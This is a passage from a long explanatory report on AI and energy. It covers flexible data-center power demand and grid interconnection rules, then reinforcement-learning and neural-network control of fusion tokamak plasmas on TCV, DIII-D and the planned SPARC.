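|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The 0.25% is a share of energy, not of time. It equals about 22 hours at full power, but the cuts are spread over 85 hours, so they average about a quarter of the new demand. The new customers would have to cut their power use by more than a quarter in about 35 of those hours, and by more than half in about 12.

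The 76 GW is about ten times RAND's highest figure for grid-enhancing technologies. It is also more than the 52 GW increase in average American data center demand that Smith and colleagues forecast between 2024 and 2030. If even half of the 76 GW is usable, flexible demand could make more power available for AI than any of the cooling or power-line methods.

### What the estimate leaves out

The biggest omission in the study by Norris and colleagues is the limits of power lines. They compared total demand with total peak demand in each region, without checking whether the electricity could reach a particular site. In the earlier example of three connected buses, the weak line limited the data center at every hour of the year, so a promise to cut demand at the regional peak would not have helped. The researchers say their results are not an accurate estimate of how much demand the grid can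 add.

They also left out how quickly power plants can start and change their output. The hours of highest demand are not always the hours of greatest shortage. On a grid with a lot of solar power, supply can be tightest after sunset, when demand has already started to fall. Plant owners also schedule much of their maintenance for spring and fall, so some of the apparent spare capacity in those seasons isn't available.

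Norris and colleagues give reasons the estimate might instead be too low. For example, regions have more generating capacity than their past peaks required. But grid operators keep that margin for breakdowns and extreme weather, so they are unlikely to offer all of it to data centers.

The data also end in 2024, and ordinary growth in demand uses up the same spare capacity. PJM accounted for 13 of the 76 GW. In July 2026 it tried to buy enough capacity for 2028/29 and fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to the investor newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). In a region already short at the peak, a flexible data center would have to cut its demand more often than the study suggests.

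### Ways to use less power

The gentlest method is to cap the power of each chip. The chip then lowers its voltage and its clock frequency, the number of steps it takes per second. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly:

**power = constant × voltage² × frequency**

Lowering a chip's voltage and clock frequency by 10% each cuts its switching power by 27% but slows it by only about 10%. Further reductions save less power for the speed lost, because chips also leak current and stop working below a minimum voltage. In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) tested power caps on Nvidia A100 chips, which are rated at 400 watts. Jobs slowed slightly at caps just below that level and much more at lower ones. At medium caps, training a model from scratch slowed more than fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or inference.

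Pausing jobs cuts demand more. The software first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so training can resume from there. The software can also move a job onto fewer chips, where it continues more slowly.

These methods are easiest to apply in a data center with many separate jobs. In a single large training run, the chips combine their results at every update, so slowing some of them leaves the others waiting. The operator would have to slow or pause the whole run to cut demand.

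Data centers can also move work to a site where power is plentiful. Google already delays non-urgent computing when local grids are under stress, and Norris and colleagues report that the company also wants to shift work between locations. Moving work saves computing time only if the other site has idle chips, which is unlikely while chips are scarce.

A data center with batteries or on-site generators can draw less power from the grid without slowing its chips. Covering a cut of 250 MW for 1.7 hours would require batteries that can deliver 425 MWh. Batteries are also useful for inference, which can't be put off until the evening because users are waiting for answers.

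### What the software decides

Emerald AI, a startup, makes software called Conductor that chooses between capping, pausing and moving jobs to fewer chips. Colangelo and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A forecast of grid demand shows when the next peak is likely, and the utility specifies how much to cut and for how long.
2. Each job has a label for how much it may slow down over three to six hours: not at all, 10%, 25% or 50%.
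3. A simulator predicts each job's speed and power use under different settings, based on measurements of the job made in advance.
4. The software picks a combination of settings that meets the power target and keeps every job within its limit. It can concentrate the slowdown on the most flexible jobs or spread it more evenly.
5. It sends the new power limits to the chips and tells jobs to pause or continue.

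Machine learning is most useful for forecasting demand and predicting how jobs will respond. The simulator's typical error was 4.5% of average power. Choosing the settings is a more conventional optimization problem, though the software needs a good deal of information about AI workloads.

The labels decide how much power the software can save. In one test mix, 14 of 32 servers ran jobs that could slow by 50%, 4 ran jobs that could slow by 25%, and 14 ran inference that could not slow at all. If power fell in proportion to speed, the largest possible cut would be:

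**(14 × 50% + 4 × 25%) ÷ 32 = 25%**

That is just enough to meet the 25% target that the utilities set in Emerald AI's field trial. Power caps can do somewhat better than proportional, but a data center with more inference would still have trouble reaching the target without batteries.

### The Phoenix trial

Emerald AI tested its Conductor software in May 2025 on 256 A100 chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. On two days, the software cut the chips' power by 25% for three hours during a local utility's peak. It reduced and restored power gradually, over 15 minutes, and avoided a surge afterward. In another test, based on a 2020 emergency in California, it cut power by 15%, then by a further 10%.

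Emerald AI and its partners ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs and report that the software met the power target every time and slowed no job by more than its label allowed. Ten of the 15 people who wrote the paper work for Emerald AI, and the rest work for NVIDIA, one of the utilities or EPRI, so these are largely the company's own claims.

The trial was also very small. At their rated power, 256 of these chips draw about 102 kilowatts, so the cut was at most 26 kilowatts. A 1-gigawatt site making the same percentage cut would drop 250 megawatts, nearly 10,000 times as much. The jobs used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

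The 25% refers to the power used by the chips, not the whole data center. GPUs use about 41% of the electricity at a typical AI site, so the cut by itself would have lowered the site's total demand by about 10%. Cooling and other equipment would also use somewhat less, so the reduction at the utility's meter would probably be between 10% and 25%.

Even a full 25% cut would not meet the conditions in the Duke study. Colangelo and colleagues write that cuts of roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 GW of data centers. That closely matches the Duke study's result for a 0.5% limit, but in that result 25% is only the average cut. In about 71 of the 177 hours with cuts, the new customers would have to cut more than 25%.

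### GridCARE in Oregon

A project in Hillsboro, Oregon, used AI to find out how much flexible demand the local grid could take. In a joint press release, the utility Portland General Electric and the startup GridCARE (2025) claimed that their first project would make more than 80 MW available to data centers in 2026. They expected a total of more than 400 MW by 2029 and credited a "generative AI-forecasting methodology".

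Utility Dive reports that GridCARE models demand hour by hour and looks for times when batteries or on-site generators could relieve the grid. The companies said some data centers would connect years earlier than expected. But GridCARE's chief executive said the approach applies well-understood tools to grid planning, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on new AI.

The data centers may not have to slow their chips much, if at all. St. John reports in *Oregon utility tries out a faster, cheaper way to power data centers* that Aligned Data Centers is building a 31 MW battery across the street from its Hillsboro site as part of the project. The software helps the utility decide where and when it needs flexibility, and the battery supplies some of that flexibility.

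### A 1 GW site connected two years early

Suppose a company has finished a site with 1 GW of computing equipment but would have to wait two years for firm service. The utility offers to connect it now if it gives up 0.25% of its energy. Compared with waiting, the company gains:

**2 − (2 × 0.0025) = 1.995 GW-years of operation**

If the arrangement continued after the two years, the cuts would remove another 0.0025 GW-years each year and take about 800 years to cancel the gain.

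The calculation assumes that the chips would otherwise have sat idle for two years. While chips are scarce, many of them would probably have run elsewhere. If 80% would have run elsewhere, the world gains only about 0.4 GW-years of computing.

The energy figure also understates the cost of the cuts, because the owner keeps paying for idle chips. In Epoch AI's cost model, giving up 0.25% of a year's operation saves about $1.5 million in electricity, but the owner still pays about $20 million in other costs. If the computing rents for $10–13 billion a year, the lost share would have earned $25–33 million.

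A site that could only switch off completely would lose all 85 hours, about 1% of the year, and $97–126 million in rent. Waiting for power costs an owner with finished servers around $1 billion a month, so getting power even a few days sooner would make up for that loss.

### Why few data centers have done this

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2012 that data centers could typically cut their demand by 10% within 6 to 15 minutes. Few operators took part in programs that pay customers for such cuts, and Norris and colleagues give several reasons. Operators sign contracts that promise constant service and penalize interruptions. Many operators rent space to several companies, which would have to agree on who cuts and who gets paid. Most programs were also designed for factories, and the payments were small.

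Payments have become more attractive where capacity is scarce. At PJM's capped price of $325 per megawatt per day, 250 MW of capacity costs about $30 million a year. A site paid that much to be ready to cut 250 MW could roughly cover the lost rent in the example, although some of the required cuts would be deeper.

The growth of inference may make data centers less flexible. Smith and colleagues expect training's share of AI server power to shrink by 2030. Some inference can wait, such as processing a batch of documents overnight, but a chatbot's users expect an answer in seconds.

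Utilities also worry about relying on these cuts. If a 1 GW site promises to cut its demand and its software fails, the grid may be short by hundreds of megawatts when demand is highest. A sudden drop in demand can also disturb the voltage on nearby lines. Trabish (2026) reports in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data centers were still looking for common operating guidelines in June 2026. Without them, a planner may not trust the promised cuts enough to skip a grid upgrade.

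### What regulators had adopted by late 2026

The rule closest to the example comes from Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which operates the grid in part of the central United States. In June 2026 FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved SPP's service that lets large customers connect before the upgrades for firm service are ready. For up to seven years, these customers receive non-firm service, which the operator can interrupt. The law firm Orrick's summary, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), also reports that PJM had adopted interruptible services for data centers beside power plants.

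Texas started earlier. FERC's order to regional operators doesn't cover the state's grid operator, ERCOT, which has had an interim process since 2022 for large customers that want to connect within two years. By 2023, more than 750 MW of computing demand had registered with ERCOT as controllable, according to Norris and colleagues.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large customers. The orders covered five subjects, including new services for customers that can adjust their demand. The law firm Van Ness Feldman notes that FERC also told the operators to consider interim service while upgrades are under construction.

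PJM proposed a compulsory version in August. From June 2027, new data centers of 50 MW or more that did not bring their own new generating capacity would have been the first to lose power in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). State regulators generally oversee sales to final customers, so a grid operator can't decide on its own which of those customers to cut off.

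The operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. These proposals still need FERC's approval, so in most of the country a data center that wants to trade flexibility for an earlier connection has to negotiate its own arrangement with the local utility.

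## Machine-learning control of fusion plasmas

To build a fusion power plant, engineers must first keep a gas hotter than the center of the sun away from the machine's walls. Researchers have trained neural networks to do parts of this job on several experimental machines, in pulses that mostly last a few seconds. None of those machines has produced more fusion power than its heating systems put into the fuel.

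### How a tokamak holds its fuel

Fusion releases energy by merging light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most planned fusion power plants would use a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, as fuel. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they merge only if they collide very fast, which requires temperatures above 100 million °C. At that temperature the electrons have separated from the nuclei, and the fuel is a plasma.

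A plasma this hot would damage any solid container and cool on contact, but a magnetic field can hold it because charged particles spiral tightly around magnetic field lines. The most studied machine for this is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber. Magnetic coils wrapped around the tube create a field that runs the long way around the ring.

That field alone cannot confine the plasma. The coils are closer together on the inner side of the ring, so the field is stronger there and each particle spirals slightly more tightly. As a result, the loops don't quite close, and the particle drifts up or down. Nuclei and electrons drift in opposite directions, and the separated charges create an electric field that pushes the whole plasma outward into the wall.

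A tokamak prevents this by driving a large electric current through the plasma. The current adds a magnetic field that runs the short way around the tube, so the combined field lines wind around the ring like the stripes on a candy cane. A particle following one of these lines passes through both the top and bottom halves of the plasma. The drift moves it away from the center in one half and back in the other. A coil in the hole of the ring induces the plasma current, much as a transformer does, but only while the coil's own current is changing. This is one reason tokamaks usually run in pulses.

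Additional coils set the plasma's position and shape. A tall plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but the coils that stretch it pull on its top and bottom. If the plasma moves up slightly, the upper coils pull harder, and without a correction it soon hits the top of the chamber.

Plasma can also tear. The safety factor, *q*, is the number of times a field line goes the long way around the ring for each time it goes the short way. Where *q* is a simple fraction or a whole number such as 2, a field line soon returns to its starting point, and small disturbances there can reinforce themselves. Because the plasma has some electrical resistance, the lines can break and reconnect into separate loops called magnetic islands, which let heat leak out. The growth of these islands is called a tearing instability.

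A large tearing instability can cause a disruption, in which the plasma loses its heat and current within milliseconds. The heat strikes the wall, and the collapsing current puts large forces on the metal structure. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues describe tearing as the leading cause of disruptions. They warn that even a few disruptions could permanently damage the inner wall of ITER, a very large tokamak that 35 countries are building together.

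### Conventional control

Engineers have controlled tokamaks for decades without machine learning. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, describe the usual method. Before the pulse, engineers calculate the coil currents that should produce the desired plasma. They then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's vertical position, horizontal position and current. Each loop typically uses a PID controller, which calculates its correction from the error, the gap between the measured value and the target:

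**correction = a × error + b × error added up over time + c × rate of change of error**

The middle term removes small, persistent errors, and the last damps sudden swings. Engineers choose *a*, *b* and *c* for each loop so that the loops don't work against each other.

Another loop controls the plasma's shape. No sensor can measure the shape directly, so software calculates it in real time from magnetic measurements around the chamber, a process called equilibrium reconstruction. The whole system usually works well, but its designers assume that the plasma responds in proportion to small changes. That assumption holds only near the planned shape, so a new shape takes a lot of expert work.

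### A single neural network for 19 coils

Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced all these loops with a single neural network. They tested it on the center's TCV, a research tokamak with a chamber 1.5 meters high and about half a meter wide. They trained the network with reinforcement learning in a simulator, because random experiments on the real machine would have been slow and risky.

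The simulator calculates how the coil voltages change the currents in the coils, the metal chamber and the plasma. At each moment it finds a plasma shape in which the magnetic force balances the pressure pushing outward:

**plasma current density × magnetic field = pressure gradient**

(The multiplication is a cross product because the force acts at right angles to both the current and the field.) The simulator is fast enough for training because it describes the pressure and the distribution of current with a few adjustable numbers and does not calculate how heat spreads through the plasma.

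The researchers specify what they want through a reward. For each goal, such as the right current or the right outline, the software converts the error into a score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores in a way that gives most weight to the worst one. One such formula, with equal weights for the goals, is:

**reward = Σ(score × e^(−5 × score)) ÷ Σ(e^(−5 × score))**

If the outline scores 0.9 and the current scores 0.3, the average is 0.6, but this formula gives 0.33. The network therefore gains little from doing well on one goal and badly on another. A simulated pulse that breaks a limit, such as one on coil current, ends early with a large penalty.

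Training uses two networks, a policy that chooses the voltages and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from each choice. The policy learns to make choices with high estimated reward. Only the policy runs on the real machine, where it has 50 microseconds to calculate each set of commands, so it is small, with about 266,000 adjustable parameters. The critic can be larger, and it has a memory that helps it infer what the sensors don't measure. Training with a critic as small and simple as the policy produced a notably worse controller. Training took one to three days in most cases, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

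In an experiment, a conventional controller starts the plasma and then hands over to the network. Ten thousand times a second, the network reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and its targets at that moment, then sets the voltage of all 19 coils. The network doesn't need a separate reconstruction of the plasma's shape.

### What the network did on TCV

In a basic test, the network raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 cm vertically and returned it to its starting condition. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm reasonable. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes, on a current of up to 150, and 0.75 cm. They then trained networks for more difficult plasmas:

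| Plasma | Why physicists study it | Typical error in outline | Typical error in current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times as tall as it is wide | Holds heat better | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| ITER's proposed shape, with extra heating | Preparation for ITER | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| A "D" facing backward (negative triangularity) | Holds heat well with a gentler pressure drop at the edge | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| "Snowflake" | Spreads the exhaust heat over more of the wall | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

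The tall plasma required the network to react very quickly. Without correction, a small vertical movement would have grown almost threefold in about 0.7 milliseconds, in which time the network could act about seven times.

The network also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this, but only after a lot of design work. With reinforcement learning, they mainly had to change the simulated starting condition and the reward.

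When the researchers trained the network only to keep the plasma's position and current steady, it learned to make the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability.

Every network ran on TCV without further adjustment after training in the simulator. To make this possible, the researchers added realistic delays and noise to the simulated sensors and power supplies. They also varied the plasma's resistance and pressure at random between simulated pulses so that the network learned to handle a range of conditions. They used the reward to steer the network away from conditions where they knew the simulator or the hardware was unreliable. For example, TCV's power supplies sometimes get stuck at zero when a current changes direction, and the network learned to command a higher voltage at that moment.

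### Accuracy and training time

The main weaknesses in 2022 were long training times and small errors that persisted throughout a pulse. Tracey, Michi and colleagues worked on both in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023).

They made the reward stricter. The original reward gave a full score for any error in the outline up to 0.5 cm, so the network had no reason to do better than that. With a reward that kept rising all the way to zero error, the average error in a simple test fell by 65% in simulation. The results on TCV were less clear:

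| Controller | Error in the simulator | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Retrained with improved software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Retrained with a stricter reward as well | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but slightly increased it on TCV, though each TCV figure comes from a single pulse. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used to train the network. They concluded that, for this test, reducing the simulated error further would help little until engineers closed the gap between the simulator and the machine.

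In a snowflake plasma on TCV, the stricter reward did cut the error in the position of the snowflake's key points from 3.66 to 1.74 cm. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically, and it disrupted 0.58 seconds after the network took over.

To reduce the persistent error in the plasma current, the researchers gave the network the average error so far as an extra input, an idea borrowed from PID control. This reduced the error considerably in simulation.

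Training was slow because the simulator needed about two seconds to calculate each 0.1-millisecond step, so a one-second pulse took around five hours to simulate. In one task, the network quickly learned to hold and move a plasma that rested against the wall, then stopped improving for a long time. It still had to learn how to detach the plasma from the wall, and it could practice this only after getting through the first part of each pulse. Tracey and colleagues split the pulse into three parts and started some copies of the simulator partway through the pulse. This cut training time from about 40 hours to 10, and the resulting controller worked on TCV.

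A trained network could also handle small changes to its task. On a scale where a perfect pulse scores 100, moving the target 2 cm lowered the score only from 98.5 to 97.3. Moving the target 20 cm lowered the score to 33.5, and in that case training the old network further was worse than training a new one from scratch.

### Steering away from a tearing instability

A controller can keep the plasma in the right shape and still lose it to an internal tearing instability. Higher pressure produces more fusion but usually makes tearing more likely. Conventional controllers can react only after a tear has started, when it may be too late.

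Seo and colleagues trained a network to avoid tearing on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States. They couldn't use a conventional simulator, because calculating when a plasma will tear takes far too long. Instead, they trained a neural network on records of earlier DIII-D pulses to predict the plasma's pressure 25 milliseconds ahead, along with a "tearability" between 0 and 1. This model then served as the training environment for the controller, with the reward:

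**reward = normalized pressure, if tearability is below the threshold**

**reward = threshold − tearability, otherwise**

Normalized pressure is the plasma's pressure relative to what its magnetic field and current are expected to hold. If the tearability threshold is 0.5, the controller receives a reward of 2.3 for a plasma with a normalized pressure of 2.3 and a tearability of 0.4. If the tearability rises to 0.6, the reward drops to −0.1. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure until the tearability is close to the threshold.

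The controller reads five profiles, including the plasma's density, temperature and pressure, each at 33 points from the center to the edge. It sets targets for the total power of the neutral beams (streams of fast atoms that heat the plasma) and for how triangular the top of the plasma should be. DIII-D's conventional control system turns these targets into coil currents and settings for the eight beams.

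Under conventional control at a normalized pressure of 2.3, a tear appeared 2.6 seconds into the pulse, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. A pulse at 1.7 was stable. With a threshold of 0.5, the learned controller kept the plasma going to the planned end of the pulse, at a higher pressure over time than the stable pulse. Pressure is valuable because, as Seo and colleagues explain, a tokamak's potential for fusion gain rises with:

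**normalized pressure ÷ (safety factor near the edge)²**

Going from 1.7 to 2.3 would improve this measure by 35%. Lowering the safety factor from 4 to 3 would improve it by 78%, but would also make disruptive tearing more likely.

The most cautious version of the controller, with a threshold of 0.2, failed. It reduced the beam power so often that the power reached a minimum the operators had set for other reasons, which the controller's training hadn't included. When a large instability developed, the model forecast it 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the controller couldn't reduce the power any further.

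Before the learned controller took over, all but one of the pulses in the session disrupted. Afterward, only two did: the failure described above and a pulse that lost its plasma current for a reason unrelated to the controller. This is encouraging, but it comes from a few pulses in one session. The low tearability that Seo and colleagues report is weaker evidence than the pulses that avoided disruption, because they estimated it with the same model they used to train the controller.

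### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have extended learned control to more machines and more of the plasma's behavior. The 2025 paper *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* reports the first use of reinforcement learning to control the shape and position of the plasma on DIII-D. The controllers reached their targets from the first pulse without extra tuning. This is good support for Degrave and colleagues' prediction that their approach would work on other tokamaks, since DIII-D is about twice the size of TCV.

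Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory have combined several learned models in a system called PACMAN. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, reports that the team tested it in five experiments on DIII-D. The system gathers and checks measurements, which the models use to predict what the plasma will do. Controllers then calculate commands, and a final stage resolves conflicts between those commands and enforces the hardware's safety limits.

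In one experiment, a model predicted a tearing instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, and PACMAN prevented it. PACMAN typically takes 20 milliseconds per cycle, so it had about ten cycles to respond. In other experiments, a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran all the heating systems, and PACMAN steered six microwave heaters at once, which no earlier algorithm could do optimally. A 20-millisecond cycle is fast enough to control heating but would be much too slow for the vertical instability on TCV, so a tokamak still needs a faster controller for its coils.

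The researchers took months to install the first model but only a couple of days to install the second. A team that can retrain and replace a model within a week can learn from many more of its pulses.

Other work covers the beginning and end of a pulse. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to plan how to shut a plasma down safely. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026), from the company Next Step Fusion, describes a network trained to raise the current from a small starting plasma, so far only in a simulator of the Chinese tokamak EAST.

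Their network receives its targets as inputs, so a single network can attempt many different pulses. The aim is to save engineers from tuning a new controller every time they want to simulate a new pulse. Adishchev and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of targets:

| Target plasma current | Detached the plasma from the wall | Kept it detached to the end of the 1.2-second pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 73% |
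| 250–300 kA | 98% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 58% |

A 58% success rate would be unacceptable on a large tokamak, but here a failure wastes only a simulation run. Adishchev and colleagues also believe that some of the high-current targets are impossible without extra heating. If they are right, engineers can learn from the failures which pulses to avoid.

### TORAX

DeepMind's 2022 simulator could predict the plasma's shape but not how hot its center would get or how much fusion it would produce. Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2024), in *TORAX*, describe a simulator that DeepMind built to fill this gap and released as open-source software. It treats the plasma as a set of nested layers and calculates how four things change from the center to the edge: the heat of the nuclei, the heat of the electrons, the density of particles and the electric current. For heat, each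 layer follows a simple balance:

**change in heat = heating + heat arriving from neighboring layers − heat leaving**

The four calculations affect one another. For example, hotter plasma conducts electricity better, which changes how the current spreads and therefore the magnetic field that holds the heat in.

The rate at which heat leaks outward is hard to calculate because most of the leak comes from small-scale turbulence, which takes enormous computation to simulate. TORAX can estimate the leak almost immediately with a neural network trained to imitate detailed turbulence calculations. Citrin and colleagues compared TORAX with an established simulator, RAPTOR, and the two agreed on the simulated plasma profiles. This shows that TORAX solves its equations correctly, but checking how well those equations describe a particular tokamak requires measurements.

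TORAX is also differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in any input would change the result. Suppose a planned pulse has 100 adjustable settings. An engineer using an ordinary simulator would need 101 runs to find how each one affects fusion power, one as planned and one for each setting. A differentiable simulator can calculate all 100 effects with roughly as much computation as a few runs. Optimization software can then adjust all the settings at once in the direction that most increases fusion power.

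*TokaGrad* (2026) presents a newer differentiable simulator and reports that its results were consistent with those of TORAX for a plasma in its ordinary state. But TORAX did not include the same differentiable treatment of the transition to H-mode. In H-mode, which many planned pulses rely on, the edge of the plasma holds heat much better.

### The partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems

In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced a research partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company building a tokamak called SPARC. CFS intends SPARC to be the first tokamak to produce more power from fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma. Google has also invested in CFS. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes work in three areas.

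Simulation is the most advanced part of this work. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) was already using TORAX every day to plan SPARC's pulses, and one of its managers said it had saved "countless hours" of setting up simulations. Previously, CFS could simulate a pulse only with a patchwork of programs in several languages, according to the company's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level*.

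DeepMind is also using TORAX to search for good ways to run SPARC. Operators have to choose the coil currents, fuel injection and heating power throughout each pulse. Reinforcement learning, or an evolutionary search that repeatedly modifies the best candidates, can test huge numbers of combinations in simulation. The goal can be the most fusion power within the machine's limits, or a pulse that will still work if TORAX is somewhat wrong. The second goal may be more useful for a new machine, since nobody knows yet how accurate the simulator is.

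The third area is real-time control. SPARC will release intense heat onto a small part of its wall. One way to protect the wall is to spread the heat over a larger area by sweeping its point of contact back and forth. DeepMind is studying whether reinforcement learning can do this well while keeping the rest of the plasma under control. DeepMind also suggests using reinforcement learning to tune a conventional controller for each pulse, which would leave a well-understood system in charge.

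By late 2026 the partnership had grown into a larger project. On October 8, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed a CFS-led "digital twin" of SPARC among 12 projects sharing $159 million. A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep updating with measurements from the real machine. CFS had been developing one with Nvidia and Siemens. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that CFS compared the twin to a virtual airplane and DeepMind's AI to a co-pilot.

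*NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a plan by four national laboratories and several companies, including DeepMind and Nvidia, to combine detailed plasma simulations with faster models trained on the simulation results. They want to forecast a full pulse in under 20 minutes, so that operators can use the results of one pulse to choose the settings for the next. They will first test the methods on an operating tokamak.

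SPARC was still under construction in October 2026. DeepMind's software has helped to plan its pulses but hasn't controlled a plasma in it, and the 20-minute forecast is still a goal. Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an August post on the CFS blog, described the demonstration of net energy as still to come.

### Longer pulses and plasmas that heat themselves

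Learned controllers have had little testing on long pulses. Experiments on TCV last one or two seconds, while ITER's main operating plan calls for more than 300. Small errors can build up over that time. In the test where the stricter reward made the controller less accurate on TCV, the error was low at first and grew during the pulse, probably because the coil currents drifted away from those the network was trained on.

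Long pulses are also harder to simulate. At the speed Tracey and colleagues reported, a 300-second pulse would take about 69 days to simulate. Splitting the pulse into parts or using a faster simulator would help. Large plasmas also tend to change more slowly, so their controllers may not need steps as short as 0.1 milliseconds.

Another difference from today's tokamaks is that a power plant's plasma would mostly heat itself. ITER is designed to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of external heating. About a fifth of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion stays in the plasma, so fusion would supply around 100 MW of heating, twice as much as the external systems. Halving the external heating would therefore reduce total heating by only a sixth at first, compared with about half on DIII-D, where nearly all the heating is external.

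A controller like the one Seo and colleagues built, which relies partly on beam power, would therefore have less influence over a plasma in ITER and would need new training data. The Joint European Torus, a British tokamak, set a record by producing 59 megajoules of fusion energy over five seconds, an average of about 12 MW, but its plasma supplied only 2–3 MW of its own heating. Until SPARC or ITER runs, researchers will have to train controllers for strongly self-heated plasmas in simulations, with few measurements to check those simulations against.

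A plant may also have fewer sensors, because fusion releases neutrons that damage equipment close to the plasma. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) suggests that neural networks might eventually control a plasma accurately without magnetic sensors inside the chamber, but leaves this to future work.

### Few chances to fail

Researchers can tolerate disruptions on DIII-D. Seo and colleagues trained their model to recognize tearing using records of many pulses in which it had occurred, and their own session added several more. ITER can't collect data this way if a few disruptions could ruin its wall. SPARC's operators will have to train their disruption models mostly on data from other tokamaks and simulations, then correct them carefully using data from SPARC's early pulses.

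Degrave and colleagues trained their network to avoid disruptions in simulation, but say this doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them on a real machine. They recommend a simpler backup controller or a safe shutdown system for tokamaks that can't tolerate certain disruptions. PACMAN's final stage, which keeps every command within the hardware's limits, offers some of this protection. But a permitted command could still make the plasma unstable, and shutting down a plasma too quickly can itself cause a disruption.

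### How much better than conventional control?

There is better evidence that learned controllers save design work than that they control a plasma more accurately. Degrave and colleagues produced very different plasmas by changing mainly the reward and the targets, while a conventional team would have had to redesign several control loops. A year later, Tracey and colleagues acknowledged that reinforcement learning still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional feedback, including less accurate control, and that these drawbacks had limited its use.

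None of these experiments compared a learned controller with a carefully tuned conventional one over many similar pulses, the way the chiller trial compared two controllers on alternate days. Seo and colleagues came closest, but their reference pulses used conventional feedback that aimed for a fixed pressure and could not predict tearing. An earlier team had used machine learning to predict tearing on DIII-D and cut the beam power when the risk rose. Seo and colleagues operated under harder conditions, so some of the improvement probably came from also controlling the plasma's shape, but they didn't test the two methods side by side.

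Reinforcement learning may not be the best way to train such a network. The inverse Grad–Shafranov approach, named after the equation for the balance between pressure and magnetic force, derives its controller from a mathematical analysis of the control problem. In experiments on TCV, it shaped plasmas precisely and was more flexible than the usual planning tools. In simulation, a single network controlled many different shapes. The approach isn't in routine use on TCV yet, so operators don't know how it compares over hundreds of ordinary pulses.

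## From a controlled plasma to a working fusion plant

To work as a power plant, a tokamak must not only hold its plasma steady but also produce more energy than its own equipment uses, make most of its own fuel, and keep running while neutrons damage its walls. Control software helps a lot with some of these requirements and hardly at all with others. Even if the best-funded company keeps to its schedule, fusion will probably supply less than 2 GW by the end of 2035, while American AI may need 100 GW by 2030.

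### Density, temperature and confinement

Nuclei fuse often enough to be useful only if the plasma is hot, fairly dense and well insulated. Physicists measure the insulation by the confinement time, which is the heat energy in the plasma divided by the rate at which it loses heat. At around 170 million °C, a mixture of deuterium and tritium can keep itself hot with no outside heating if:

**density × temperature × confinement time ≥ about 3 × 10²¹**

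Density is measured in nuclei per cubic meter, time in seconds, and temperature in kiloelectronvolts (1 kiloelectronvolt is about 11.6 million °C). A plasma at 15 kiloelectronvolts with 2 × 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter (over 100,000 times thinner than air) would need a confinement time of one second.

A plasma with outside heating can fall short of this value and still produce a lot of fusion. Its plasma gain, *Q*, is the fusion power divided by the outside heating power. Since a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma, the share of the self-heating value needed for a given gain is:

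**share = Q ÷ (Q + 5)**

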